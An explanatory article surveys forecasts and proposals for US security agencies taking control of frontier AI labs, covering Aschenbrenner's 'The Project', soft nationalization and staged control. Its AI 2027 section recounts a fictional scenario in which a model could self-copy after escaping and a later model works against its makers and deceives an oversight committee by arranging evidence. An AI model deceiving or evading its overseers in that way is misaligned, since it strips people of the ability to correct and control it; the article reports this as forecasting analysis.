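# Forecasts that national-security agencies will take over frontier AI

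## What control by national-security agencies would mean

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the few companies that build them. In the United States, these are private companies funded by investors, and their executives decide what to train and when to sell it. Government agencies buy the products and sometimes test them. Several forecasters predict that once AI systems matter enough to military power, US defense and intelligence agencies will take charge of the best ones. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the best-known version of this forecast in June 2024 in *IV. The Project*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have some form of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people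 do.

### Four meanings of "takeover"

A "takeover" can mean nationalization in the ordinary sense, where the state acquires a company or its assets. It can also mean that officials direct research by choosing what the company builds, or that they decide who may run a model and whether the public gets it. In the loosest usage, the word even covers testing, where government staff examine a model for dangerous abilities but the company still makes every decision.

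In other industries, the government has some kinds of control over a company without having others. The Food and Drug Administration must approve a new medicine before a drug company can sell it, but the agency does not own the company or choose its research. Lockheed Martin belongs to its shareholders, yet the government decides which fighter jets it wants from the company and which countries may buy them.

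The Cairo Review's June 2026 essay *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that talk of nationalization hides more precise questions: who has custody of a model, who controls access to it, who authorizes its release and who has final authority. Custody matters because a trained model consists of numbers, called "weights", and anyone who copies the weights has the model.

In these forecasts, a takeover happens when security agencies replace companies and civilian agencies in making the final decisions about frontier models, regardless of who owns the companies.

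### A ladder of control

Several arrangements fall between a friendly test and outright state ownership. The table lists them in order for an invented company, Larkfield, which has private investors and one of the best models in the world.

| Rung | Who tests the model | Who decides on release | Who directs the research | Who owns Larkfield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing | Larkfield, and the government by invitation | Larkfield | Larkfield | Investors |
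| Compulsory reporting | Larkfield, which must report its results | Larkfield | Larkfield | Investors |
| Release control | Larkfield and the government | The government | Larkfield | Investors |
| Classified development | The government, for secret models | The government | The government, for secret models | Investors |
| Priority access | The government | The government | Mostly the government, through its claim on computing power | Investors |
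| State ownership | The government | The government | The government | The government |

At the lowest level of control, Larkfield voluntarily lets government testers in. They find that its new model can break into hospital networks, so Larkfield adds safeguards and releases the model on schedule. Real agreements of this kind exist. In May 2026 the Commerce Department's testing unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), announced new ones with xAI, Microsoft and Google DeepMind in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often gave it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed so that testers could see the models' underlying capabilities.

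Under compulsory reporting, Larkfield must tell the government that it plans to train a large model and what its safety tests found, but it still decides what to do about the results. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 created such a duty in 2023 for models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. But Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) points out in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that the order never required companies to run any particular test. President Trump rescinded it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

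The third rung is the first on which an agency can overrule Larkfield. The company finishes a model and wants to sell it, but the agency refuses, or makes the company wait until electric utilities have patched the flaws that the model can find. Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, disclaims any authority for a mandatory licensing or preclearance system. That same month, however, the government required Anthropic to suspend access to one of its models. Release control can evidently come through a single order, without a standing rule.

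Classified development takes place inside the company. Two hundred Larkfield researchers move to a guarded building, where they need security clearances and are not allowed to tell their former colleagues what they are doing. Officials specify what the secret model should be good at, and its weights stay on government-controlled machines. Meanwhile, the rest of Larkfield sells its ordinary assistant to law firms and schools.

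Then a military crisis breaks out, and Larkfield has to fill the Pentagon's orders first. For a year, they take up most of its data centers. The company is still allowed to train its next commercial model, but it has no chips left to train it on. Hastings-Woodhouse outlines a similar outcome for the whole industry. The Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president give defense orders priority over a company's other work, might allow the government to take so much computing power that no one outside its own project could train a frontier model. This would not require literal nationalization, she writes, "though it could produce a similar result in practice". Whether the act allows this is disputed.

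Larkfield's shareholders still own all their shares. They elect the board and collect the profits, which may be large because the state pays for what it uses. If the Treasury now bought every share, it would matter a great deal to the investors but would change little about what the model does or who may use it. Writers on the subject use the term "soft nationalization" for this gradual growth of government control over companies that stay private.

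Ownership can also change without control changing. The Trump administration has taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel, and the Cairo Review essay reports that in June 2026 Trump showed interest in public stakes in the leading AI companies. A minority stake does not by itself let the Pentagon choose what a company trains. A government also need not take the steps toward control in order. It could go straight from voluntary testing to priority access if it were in a hurry, or stop at reporting for decades if it felt less urgency.

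The ladder measures how much control the state has taken, but doesn't show which part of the state holds it. If the Commerce Department approves Larkfield's releases, that is civilian regulation, like the kind drug companies face. If an intelligence agency makes the same decision on secret grounds, security agencies have taken over, even though this is three rungs below state ownership. State ownership, the top rung, doesn't necessarily put a security agency in charge. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* proposes public ownership in which the research side would operate like a national laboratory, overseen by Congress, and the data centers like a water or power utility. Some existing national laboratories design nuclear weapons, however, so operating like a national laboratory doesn't rule out control by a security agency.

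### The American agencies and Congress

The main civilian body is the Commerce Department, which works on AI testing through CAISI, a unit of its National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the AI Safety Institute as CAISI in June 2025. CAISI is now officially the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, though NIST's pages still use an older name too. The Trump administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, whereas the forecasts use "superintelligence" only for AI far more capable than the best humans in almost every field.

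CAISI's job is to be the industry's main contact in the government, sign voluntary agreements with developers, and lead unclassified evaluations of dangers such as hacking and biological or chemical weapons. That job doesn't include the power to stop a release. The Commerce Department's stronger power is control over exports, which belongs to a different office.

The Pentagon, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025, is mainly a customer that buys AI for the armed forces. Three days after Executive Order 14409, Trump signed a memorandum directing the military and intelligence agencies to work with industry to give their staff broad access to the most advanced models, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Because the Pentagon is such a large customer, it can ask for a great deal in a contract without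 any new law.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Pentagon, intercepts foreign communications, breaks codes and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks. It therefore has reason both to use AI models that are good at hacking and to worry about them. Since June 2026, its director has also used a classified test of cyber abilities to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can decline to hand over such a model early but, as Breaking Defense (2026) observed, cannot opt out of the assessment.

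The Director of National Intelligence coordinates the country's intelligence agencies, including the NSA, and advises the president, but has less direct command than the title suggests. On October 4, 2026, Trump put the director, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new federal AI task force. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton...* (2026) lists among the task force's other members the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer-protection and competition regulator. The task force reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff. It is hard to classify as either security or civilian control because an intelligence official leads it and its members include civilian regulators.

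Congress could create a permanent licensing system, fund a government AGI project or forbid one. So far the executive branch has mostly acted alone. The Congressional Research Service notes that the June order relies on money Congress had already appropriated and leaves open how agencies will pay for some of the new work. It also asks lawmakers to consider whether to keep the voluntary approach or require tests before release. A later president can revoke an executive order, as happened with Biden's, so a lasting increase in government control would probably require a law.

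### The atomic precedent

The precedent forecasters use most is the development of the atomic bomb. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted by the physicist Leo Szilard, alerting President Roosevelt that such a weapon might be possible, and Roosevelt set up a small Advisory Committee on Uranium. The committee moved slowly. By Aschenbrenner's account, the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 in research money, and when the British government concluded in 1941 that a bomb was inevitable, the committee ignored its report for months more. A full-scale effort began only in December 1941, under a civilian wartime research office. In 1942 the Army took charge of what became the Manhattan Project and put General Leslie Groves in command. Groves hired companies and universities to build and run much of it. The chemical company DuPont operated the plutonium works at Hanford, and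 the University of California managed the Los Alamos laboratory. After the war Congress debated whether soldiers or civilians should control atomic energy. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave control to the civilian Atomic Energy Commission, which took over the Army's plants and laboratories on January 1, 1947.

The case shows that a government can ignore a technology for two years and then mobilize within months, and that an army can run a secret program largely through contractors. It also shows that security control can end, although the commission went on making bombs for the military. It is much weaker evidence about taking control away from companies, because there was no private bomb industry to take over and the Army received the project from another part of the government. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) acknowledges that nuclear technology was under government control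 from the start, but still expects AI to reach a similar outcome in a different way. It expects the state to control the strategic uses and leave the underlying science alone, which is well short of ownership on the ladder.

### Forecasts and proposals

A proposal for what governments should do about frontier AI is not evidence that they will do it. Events can prove a forecast wrong, but a critic of a proposal has to show that its results would be bad or that a better option exists. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) cites that recommendation as part of a growing call for deeper government involvement, on the ground that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated the American AI companies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA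 for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an American-led partnership between companies and allied governments that would get the most advanced chips first and gradually absorb the private developers.

Whether a government AI project is likely is a separate question from whether it is wise. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) expect governments to become more involved as AI becomes more important militarily and economically. They describe a US national project as one possible form of this involvement, but judge it unacceptably dangerous. They recommend building the means for an international halt to frontier AI development instead. Hastings-Woodhouse designs safeguards for a centralized government project without taking a position on whether one is likely or wise.

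Aschenbrenner is harder to classify as a forecaster or an advocate. He writes that "my main claim is not normative, but descriptive", but the paragraph just before that repeats, in varying words, that "we will need the government". The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* fairly describes him as someone who "both calls for and expects" a new Manhattan Project.

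Writers mix predictions that national-security agencies will take control of frontier AI with arguments that they should, because one premise seems to support both. If superintelligence will decide wars, officials have a strong motive to control it, and a citizen may well think that they should. But for the forecast to come true, officials must also notice in time, agree among themselves and find the legal means, and governments regularly fail to act in their apparent interests. Writers also gain rhetorically by treating a government project as inevitable, because they can skip the question of whether to have one and go straight to how to run it well.

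Predictions about what governments will do can also influence the governments that read them. The Cairo Review essay raises this worry about nuclear comparisons: the more AI executives describe their products as close to weapons, the stronger they make the case for exceptional state authority over them, so the analogy may help bring about state control. If Washington started an AGI project after years of such talk, the forecasters would have been right, but it would be hard to tell how much they had encouraged the project.

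## The forecast in Situational Awareness

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems much smarter than their human supervisors. OpenAI dismissed him in the spring of 2024. The blogger Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, relays Aschenbrenner's account that he had sent OpenAI's board a memo about security and that the talks over his exit also touched on his view that the state should take over AGI. OpenAI has not commented publicly on the details.

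The essays in Situational Awareness came out on June 4, 2024, and run to 165 pages. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had worked at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that he could imagine a general or national security official reading them and deciding to act. An AI governance expert told the magazine that the ideas were not new.

Aschenbrenner also founded an investment firm, Situational Awareness LP, whose filings show heavy bets on electricity and computing power (Fortune, 2026). Figures for the fund's size before July 2026 range from more than $20 billion (Hedgeweek, *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*) to $45 billion (Fortune, 2026). The fund did much of this betting with borrowed money. When AI stocks fell in July, he had to sell most of its public shares to the investment firm Citadel at a discount. The fund lost 65% in the third quarter, but Dina (2026), in *Aschenbrenner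 investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*, reports that it was still up 88.5% for the year through September.

Dubach points out a conflict of interest, since the policies Aschenbrenner recommends could raise the value of his investments. His fund's losses in 2026 are poor evidence about his politics, because an investor can be right about a technology and still fail by borrowing too much. His stake in Anthropic, which Hedgeweek puts at about $5 billion, is more relevant, because an investor who expected the state to seize the leading labs by 2028 would hesitate to invest in one. The stake makes more sense if he expects shareholders to keep their property, as they do at a defense contractor.

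### From rapid progress to a government project

Aschenbrenner starts by projecting AI progress in "effective compute", the computing power used to train a model multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. He estimates that each grows a little more than threefold a year, so effective compute grows about tenfold. By the end of 2027, the best models would have about 100,000 times the effective compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. He expects this to produce another leap as large as the one from GPT-2, which he compared to a preschooler, to GPT-4, which he compared to a smart high-school student. He also expects gains from "unhobbling", his word for letting a model use abilities it already has, for instance by giving it tools or more time to think.

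Aschenbrenner also expects a frightening event to push officials to act, because they don't respond to trend lines alone. In *Situational Awareness*, he suggests that a model might help novices make biological weapons or might hack critical systems on its own, or that Chinese spies might be found to have infiltrated the American labs. He doesn't say how bad the event must be, so it is hard to tell whether it has already happened.

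Leading scientists, executives and officials would then come to agree that AGI is close. Around 2026 or 2027 the mood in Washington would turn somber, and people in the Pentagon and Congress would ask whether the country needs a Manhattan Project for AGI and decide that it does. Aschenbrenner expects The Project, his name for this effort, to be under way at some point between late 2026 and 2028. He then expects an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, in 2028 or 2029, and superintelligence by 2030.

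Each step depends on the one before, and Dubach compares the forecast to a series circuit, which fails if any component fails. Aschenbrenner describes the scenario he considers most likely but gives no probabilities. If each of the four steps (growth, fright, consensus, project) had an 80% chance of following from the last, all four would have about a 41% chance of happening.

The last step, from official alarm to a government project, is the weakest, because officials could agree that AGI is near and still choose licensing, larger contracts or a treaty with China. Aschenbrenner dismisses regulation as too slow for a year in which the situation changes every week. That is a reason to want a government project, but it supports the prediction only if officials reason the same way, and he simply says he is sure they will.

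The chapter also advocates for The Project. Aschenbrenner says twice that his main claim is descriptive, but between those statements he argues at length, under the heading "Why The Project is the only way", that private companies cannot keep out spies or be trusted with so much military power. He concludes that The Project is the only sane option. Even after he returns to description, he writes that "earlier seems better" and urges readers to work out how to make the project effective. Little of this bears on whether the project will happen. The espionage argument does, because he expects the exposure of Chinese spying to give every member of Congress a strong opinion on AI security.

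### Covid and the bomb

Aschenbrenner supports the political half of his forecast with two stories. In the first, set in late February 2020, he could see that Covid cases were growing exponentially while the mayor of New York was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows. He bought masks and bet against the stock market. Within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had approved trillions of dollars, more than 10% of gross domestic product (GDP).

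Covid shows that Congress can quickly find enormous sums for a danger it has been ignoring, but not that security agencies take over the industry concerned. Much of the money went to households and businesses, and the companies that made the vaccines remained private. Daily death counts also made the harm from Covid visible. A model capable of shutting down a power grid may do no visible harm until somebody uses it that way, so evidence of the danger could stay open to dispute for much longer.

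His second story is about Szilard, who drafted Einstein's letter. Other scientists mocked Szilard's appeals for secrecy until experiments gradually persuaded them that a bomb was possible. Once most of them believed it, Aschenbrenner writes, the government saw that it had to act. The connection seems looser from the dates he gives, since the full American effort didn't begin until nine months after the British report, when Europe had been at war for more than two years. He expects The Project to start even without a major war, but we can't learn from the history of the bomb whether a government would start such a project in peacetime.

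Both stories are about warnings that the US government eventually acted on. To estimate how often that happens, one would also have to count the warnings it never acted on, and he doesn't discuss any.

Aschenbrenner predicts that the government will be "incredibly late and hamfisted", so inaction in 2025 or 2026 would fit his forecast. The forecast can still be tested by its end date, because it will be wrong if 2028 passes without a government AGI project.

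### What The Project would look like

Aschenbrenner says The Project needn't involve literal nationalization, though it might. He expects an arrangement closer to the Pentagon's relations with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The big cloud-computing companies, the AI labs and the government might form a joint venture through defense contracts, and the labs would "voluntarily" (his quotation marks) merge into it. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, where they would face extreme vetting, constant monitoring and limits on their freedom to leave. On the ladder of control, this is at least classified development, and it probably includes priority access too, since he wants to use every available chip. Investors could still own the companies.

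The comparison with defense contractors fits how the merged lab would be owned better than it fits the merger itself. Boeing and Lockheed compete, so the Pentagon can often turn to one if it dislikes the other's offer. A merged lab would be the only American supplier of the most advanced AI, so the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos may be a closer comparison.

As a precedent for the merger, Aschenbrenner cites the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023. But those commitments covered areas such as testing and security, and they left each company free to keep competing. In a merger, founders and investors would have to give up the independence of businesses they had spent years building, so getting them to agree "voluntarily" would take far more pressure.

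Aschenbrenner expects Congress to provide trillions of dollars for chips and power. That is far more than the Manhattan and Apollo projects, his two models, cost. The New Atlantis reports from his essays that each cost 0.4% of GDP at its peak, equivalent to about $100 billion a year today. Private investors have begun to pay for some of the construction. Dubach cites Stargate, a four-year, $500 billion plan involving OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the investment company MGX. While private funding continues, Congress has less bargaining power over the labs because they need its money less.

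Congress would also provide oversight. The Manhattan Project was secret even from the vice president, but Aschenbrenner suggests that the Senate should confirm The Project's key officials. He also wants a close alliance of democracies modeled on the Quebec Agreement, the secret wartime pact in which Churchill and Roosevelt agreed to combine British and American work on the atomic bomb. Other countries would share the peaceful benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects and accepted safety rules.

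Aschenbrenner expects the companies in the joint venture to sell civilian superintelligence once the danger has passed, much as Boeing built the B-47 and B-52 bombers with the military before using the technology in the 707 passenger jet. The government would keep the military uses. He notes that private companies help make parts of nuclear weapons but may never possess a finished one, so companies would have an unusually large role in his project by comparison.

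### The predictions that have fallen due

Some of Aschenbrenner's dates had arrived by December 2026. The table includes the most important later ones for comparison.

| Prediction | His date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI brings big technology companies $100 billion or more a year | 2025/26 | Roughly met, though largely by AI startups |
| Companies worth $10 trillion | 2025/26 | Missed so far, by a wide margin |
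| Models beat people with doctorates at raw problem-solving | 2025/26 | Met |
| Key AGI breakthroughs leak to China | Mid-2025 to mid-2026 | Unclear |
| Washington debates an AGI Manhattan Project | 2026/27 | Partly met, and early |
| Agents start to automate software engineering widely | 2027/28 | Ahead of schedule at the leading labs |
| The Project is under way | Late 2026 to 2028 | Not yet due |
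| Superintelligence | 2030 | Not yet due |

The revenue he forecast has arrived, but not quite at the companies he expected. According to 凤凰网's *巨亏65%后，“AI股神”发167页信押注2028超级智能与万亿AI收入* (2026), a Chinese report on his November 2026 letter to investors, Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $1 billion in early 2025 to $81 billion in October 2026. The report also says that Anthropic and OpenAI's combined revenue would have to grow about sevenfold to reach $1 trillion, which implies that it is already well over $100 billion a year. However, he had written of "big tech companies", and by Dubach's count Google's AI revenue was still below $100 billion in May.

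His clearest miss is on share prices. Nvidia was worth $5.2 trillion in May 2026, about half the figure he gave, and chip stocks had their worst month since 2002 that July. He had wanted the boom in valuations to have a political effect, making people take AI seriously as the crash of March 2020 made them take Covid seriously. The miss matters less for that purpose than it seems to, because a $5 trillion company is hard to overlook.

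Models improved about as fast as Aschenbrenner predicted. When he wrote, the best score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, was around 60%, and he expected models to master it within a generation or two. Dubach lists GPT-5 at 88.4% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 94.3%.

Aschenbrenner's prediction about agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, isn't due until 2027 or 2028, but the leading labs have already changed how they work. The Tencent journalist 晓静 (2026), in *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信*, reports figures from his 167-page letter. At OpenAI, agents now do about eight days of work for every human working day, up from 0.7 in May 2025. Engineers at Anthropic each ship more than 45 times as much code as in 2024. The amount of code is a crude measure of useful work, and Aschenbrenner, as a large shareholder in Anthropic, has an interest in impressive numbers.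 Even if the real gains are much smaller, the prediction no longer concerns distant technology.

One of Aschenbrenner's main predictions, according to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), was that the labs would leak key AGI breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months. This prediction is harder to score because a successful theft could remain secret. Dubach thinks that Chinese labs caught up through published papers and reverse engineering rather than theft. If so, moving American researchers to a guarded building would do less to preserve the country's lead than Aschenbrenner assumes.

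Aschenbrenner expected the government to consider an AGI Manhattan Project in 2026 or 2027, but the idea came up sooner. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended its own version in 2024, and Trump's Genesis Mission order of November 2025 compared a program of AI-assisted science at the national laboratories to the Manhattan Project. Neither led to the institution Aschenbrenner described. Dubach found that, as of May 2026, the labs had not merged, Congress had not provided trillions of dollars, and no coalition of democracies had formed. The government had also loosened its controls on chip exports, though Aschenbrenner's argument suggested it would tighten them.

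Dubach concludes that dated predictions work better for computing and energy, which follow fairly regular trends, than for political coalitions. That seems right, although his count ends before the June order to Anthropic and the October task force under the Director of National Intelligence, which both gave the government a larger role without creating a project. The merger, the money and the coalition could still come about by 2028, but the accuracy of the technical predictions is no reason to expect them, since it supports only the first step of the argument.

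### The objection that AGI would not come by 2027

In August 2024 the strongest criticism concerned the technology. In *AI Timelines and National Security*, an article for the website Lawfare, Kannegieter (2024) argued that Aschenbrenner had relied on several unsupported assumptions. He wrote that language models could not reason and only matched patterns in their training data. GPT-4 got fewer than 10% of multiplication problems right once the numbers reached five digits. On the Abstract Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of visual puzzles designed to be unlike anything in the training data, the best model scored 43%, while people averaged 84%. High-quality public text might run out around 2028. Models also made up facts, and an AI researcher that based new work on its own false claims would soon be useless.

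Kannegieter said that solving these problems would take new tools and more time. The new tools arrived within months. That autumn OpenAI released o1, the first of a line of models that work through a problem at length before they answer. Aschenbrenner had predicted large gains from such extended thinking, and Kannegieter had doubted that it would help. ARC Prize, the organization behind the puzzles, has since verified that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on a harder version of them. The shortage of text also mattered less than Kannegieter had feared, because labs came to rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and getting feedback on the results.

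Models still make things up, but the labs find them useful for research. METR, an independent evaluator, estimated from Anthropic's internal data that by October 2026 the company's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before on well-defined tasks. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to help from AI, 晓静 reports. Kannegieter had cited a survey in which researchers gave a 50% chance that work like AI research would be automated by 2060, a date that now looks decades too late.

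Whether AGI will arrive by 2027 depends partly on the definition. *AGI is Here*, an online forum post from February 2026, argued that the newest models already met the standard its author would have set in 2018. Aschenbrenner's test is stricter because it requires systems that can do an AI researcher's job. Kannegieter's technical case failed, but his warning about hurried policy still holds. He warned that leaders who believe they have only three years will justify almost anything, including nationalizing labs, and that an extra decade would allow better choices. Progress since 2024 has made that extra decade less likely.

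Aschenbrenner now expects the technical milestones sooner. In the November 2026 letter, he predicts that Anthropic's model Claude will automate half of the company's research and development by June 2027 and 95% by November 2027. He expects AI systems that do research better than any human at the end of 2027, and full superintelligence in 2028. He concedes that he assumed the automation curve rather than fitting it to data.

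If the new dates are right, the order of events in the original essay no longer holds. In 2024, Aschenbrenner wanted the government to have a couple of years before the intelligence explosion to secure the labs, prepare officials and get a merged organization working. He warned that stepping in at the end would be far more chaotic. On the new schedule, even a project that began in January 2027 would have only about a year before AI outperformed the best human researchers. A project that began in 2028 would still meet his original deadline, but superintelligence would arrive that same year.

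## Other forecasts: contractors, gradual control and late takeover

Other forecasters agree with Aschenbrenner that national security concerns will draw the government into frontier AI, but doubt that this will lead to a single government project. They expect officials to work through contracts and regulations first. Some expect a direct takeover only after a crisis, or after a company has built the decisive AI system.

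### Soft nationalization

In 2024 Deric Cheng and colleagues, who study AI governance, responded to Aschenbrenner by forecasting "soft nationalization". They expect the government to add requirements gradually and to buy a company outright only as a last resort.

Their case against a single project rests partly on the industry's size. Frontier AI had drawn more than $1 trillion in private funding and involved tens of thousands of people. Microsoft, Google and Meta were each worth more than $1 trillion and had tied their AI labs closely to their other products. Buying a whole company would cost too much, while taking only the lab would damage the rest of the business and provoke a legal and political fight. Officials might also fear that ending competition between the labs would slow American research. If rules and contracts could give officials enough control, they would have little reason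 to accept these drawbacks.

That argument weakens as officials become more alarmed. A president who believed that superintelligence would decide the next war would probably find the money and legal basis for a takeover. But even a frightened government might not want to own an AI company. Security agencies could want to use a lab's hacking tools and keep them from China without wanting to run a chatbot business.

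Cheng and colleagues list thirteen groups of "policy levers", each ranging from mild to severe. Oversight could range from reports on a lab's customers to government staff permanently stationed at the lab, like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inspectors at power plants. Ownership could range from a minority stake to a full purchase, as with the railroad company Conrail in 1976. A "golden share" falls between the two, giving the government a veto over major decisions without a majority of the stock.

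One of their illustrative scenarios shows how the government could combine these levers. In late 2029, American intelligence learns that China is developing swarms of AI-controlled drones. Washington requires the labs to put substantial resources into military AI and makes key researchers get security clearances. It also restricts what the labs may share with countries outside its alliances, appoints representatives to their boards and requires permits for the best chips. Investors keep their shares, but officials now influence whom a lab hires, what it publishes, what it builds and how much computing power it has. This is somewhere around classified development on the ladder of control. The government buys a company outright only in a scenario set in 2035, after a biotech startup's AI makes lethal viruses easy to design.

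This forecast is hard to disprove because almost any new rule can count as a step toward control. Banks also have to report incidents and admit inspectors, but few people would say the government has softly nationalized them. A better test is whether controls accumulate. Trump's repeal of Biden's reporting rule in January 2025 counts against steady accumulation, but by June 2026 his administration had gone further than Biden's by ordering a company to suspend access to a model.

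### An expanding contract in AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo et al., 2025) describes month by month how a fictional company, OpenBrain, builds superintelligence. Kokotajlo and colleagues present it as an attempt at accurate prediction, not a recommendation. In the story, the government gains control mainly by adding terms to a contract.

In the AI 2027 scenario, the Pentagon quietly hires OpenBrain in late 2026 for cyber work, data analysis and research. By January 2027 the company has a model, Agent-2, that could survive and copy itself on the internet if it escaped. About 200 employees, 50 officials and the Chinese spies inside the company know what it can do.

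In February OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to the Pentagon and the White House, because the executive branch is almost the only body that could still stop the company. When someone mentions nationalization, the president's technology-industry advisers object that it would ruin a valuable company, so he adds security requirements to the contract instead. Then China steals the model's weights, and military and intelligence staff join OpenBrain's security team. By May the contract requires security clearances for everyone who works on the company's models. Some foreigners and people with suspect political views lose their positions, and so do some employees who sympathize with AI safety, for fear that they might become whistleblowers.

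By August, AI systems are doing most of the research. The government wiretaps OpenBrain's employees and catches the last Chinese spy. The White House prepares a plan to use the Defense Production Act to take rival companies' data centers and give them to OpenBrain, which would raise its share of the world's computing power from 20% to 50%. Kokotajlo and colleagues concede that this would be a political and legal nightmare if the rivals' chief executives resisted.

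In October, a whistleblower leaks a memo warning that OpenBrain's newest model, Agent-4, may be working against its makers. The White House responds by expanding the company's contract again to create an Oversight Committee of company leaders and officials, which gives the government a formal share in running OpenBrain. The White House also considers replacing the chief executive but backs off when employees protest.

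The committee must then decide whether to keep using Agent-4, with a Chinese rival only two months behind. In the "race" ending of AI 2027, it votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4's interests. The officials have gained a say over the AI, but the successor is already deceiving them by arranging the evidence the committee sees. In the "slowdown" ending, the United States merges its leading AI projects to give OpenBrain more resources, and outside researchers help make the AI safe. The resulting superintelligence obeys senior figures from OpenBrain and the government, which gives them power over everyone else.

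Neither ending is a clear takeover by security agencies, because company leaders keep their seats on the committee and the White House makes most of the large decisions. The Pentagon's contract lets the president act without Congress, which Kokotajlo and colleagues expect to be too slow and divided to intervene. They are much less sure about the type of contract, which they chose to make the story concrete.

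The military became involved sooner than in the story. The Cairo Review essay reports that Anthropic had put its Claude models into classified government systems before its clash with the Pentagon in early 2026. Anthropic refused to allow certain military uses, whereas the story's OpenBrain takes care to stay on good terms with officials. In the story, China begins to nationalize its AI research in mid-2026 and gradually merges its best researchers into one group. The Cairo Review essay, published in June 2026, describes Chinese labs that the state steers but has not absorbed. The story's most important steps toward American government control all happen in 2027, so it is too early to judge them.

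Kokotajlo and colleagues have since written another scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*. As described on a Lawfare podcast, it explores what would happen if the United States and China made their AI research highly transparent to each other to avoid a race. The scenario tests a policy proposal rather than revising the forecast of how Washington would gain control.

### Control in stages, with seizure last

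The Cairo Review essay also predicts a gradual build-up, but divides it into stages. The government first gains visibility, as companies report their large computing clusters and security incidents and officials evaluate their models. The next stage is conditional permission, when officials have a say in who may use the riskiest models and whether a company may publish its weights. During operational integration, companies develop some models in secret and come to depend on defense and intelligence contracts, while the government directs part of their computing capacity. Seizure becomes a serious option only if these measures fail to satisfy the government, or after a crisis.

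The Cairo Review essay explains this order on practical grounds, arguing that seizing a lab would start disputes over compensation, intellectual property, antitrust law and the Constitution that would be hard to settle quickly. A private company that has cleared staff and secret contracts and serves the government first in an emergency would fit the American system better because defense contractors already work that way. The essay predicts that the pressure will peak in the late 2020s, when the labs will need the government's help with chips, electricity and permits, and security agencies will want the labs' best models.

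The essay also predicts that improvised responses to crises will expand government control more than legislation will. When a dispute shows that nobody has clear authority over a model's release, officials have a reason to ask for that authority. The essay's main example is the June 2026 order to Anthropic. Amazon's cloud business had reportedly told officials about a way around the model's safeguards, which suggests that companies hosting AI models could also gain influence over their release.

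So far the stages have overlapped. By June 2026 the government had restricted one model's release while its testing agreements were still voluntary. The essay also cites reports that the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos model to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, which is already a form of operational integration. The stages therefore work better as a list of kinds of control than as a timetable. The prediction that seizure will come last can still be tested.

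### Proposals for a state project

Several of the best-known documents about a government AI project recommend or plan for one, with little discussion of how likely it is. The most official is the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's 2024 recommendation, which Hastings-Woodhouse quotes. The Commission only advises Congress, so its recommendation is stronger evidence that people in Washington were considering the idea than that lawmakers would fund it.

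Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI spent a year studying how such a project could work and interviewed more than 100 specialists. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, they recommend securing the labs and their data centers immediately, whether or not a project follows. They don't predict that there will be one, but they expect that if there is, officials will recognize the need for it suddenly and wish they had had more time to prepare.

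A hurried government takeover of the labs would be dangerous because the government would inherit weaknesses in their data centers and supply chains. A former special-forces operator who inspected one data center said that an attack costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component, and the center's security chief estimated that repairs would take at least six months. Many electrical parts for data centers come from China, and moving their production to the United States or its allies would take years.

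The Harrises conclude that if one department oversees the project, it will probably have to be the Department of Energy, which has experience with supercomputers, infrastructure and security. The NSA, the CIA and parts of the military would support it. Most of the energy, defense and security specialists they consulted doubted that the government could run the project well from day to day. The Harrises would therefore limit officials to general supervision, with close monitoring only of security, control of the AI and the chain of command. Security agencies would take over from the civilian department only if they moved from supporting the project to commanding it.

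Hastings-Woodhouse plans for a centralized project but doesn't predict one, and notes that experts disagree about how likely it is. As a reason for the government to step in, she cites research by the RAND Corporation, a policy institute, which found that companies might be unable to protect their model weights from determined foreign states without government help. But the government could provide that help without taking over the research.

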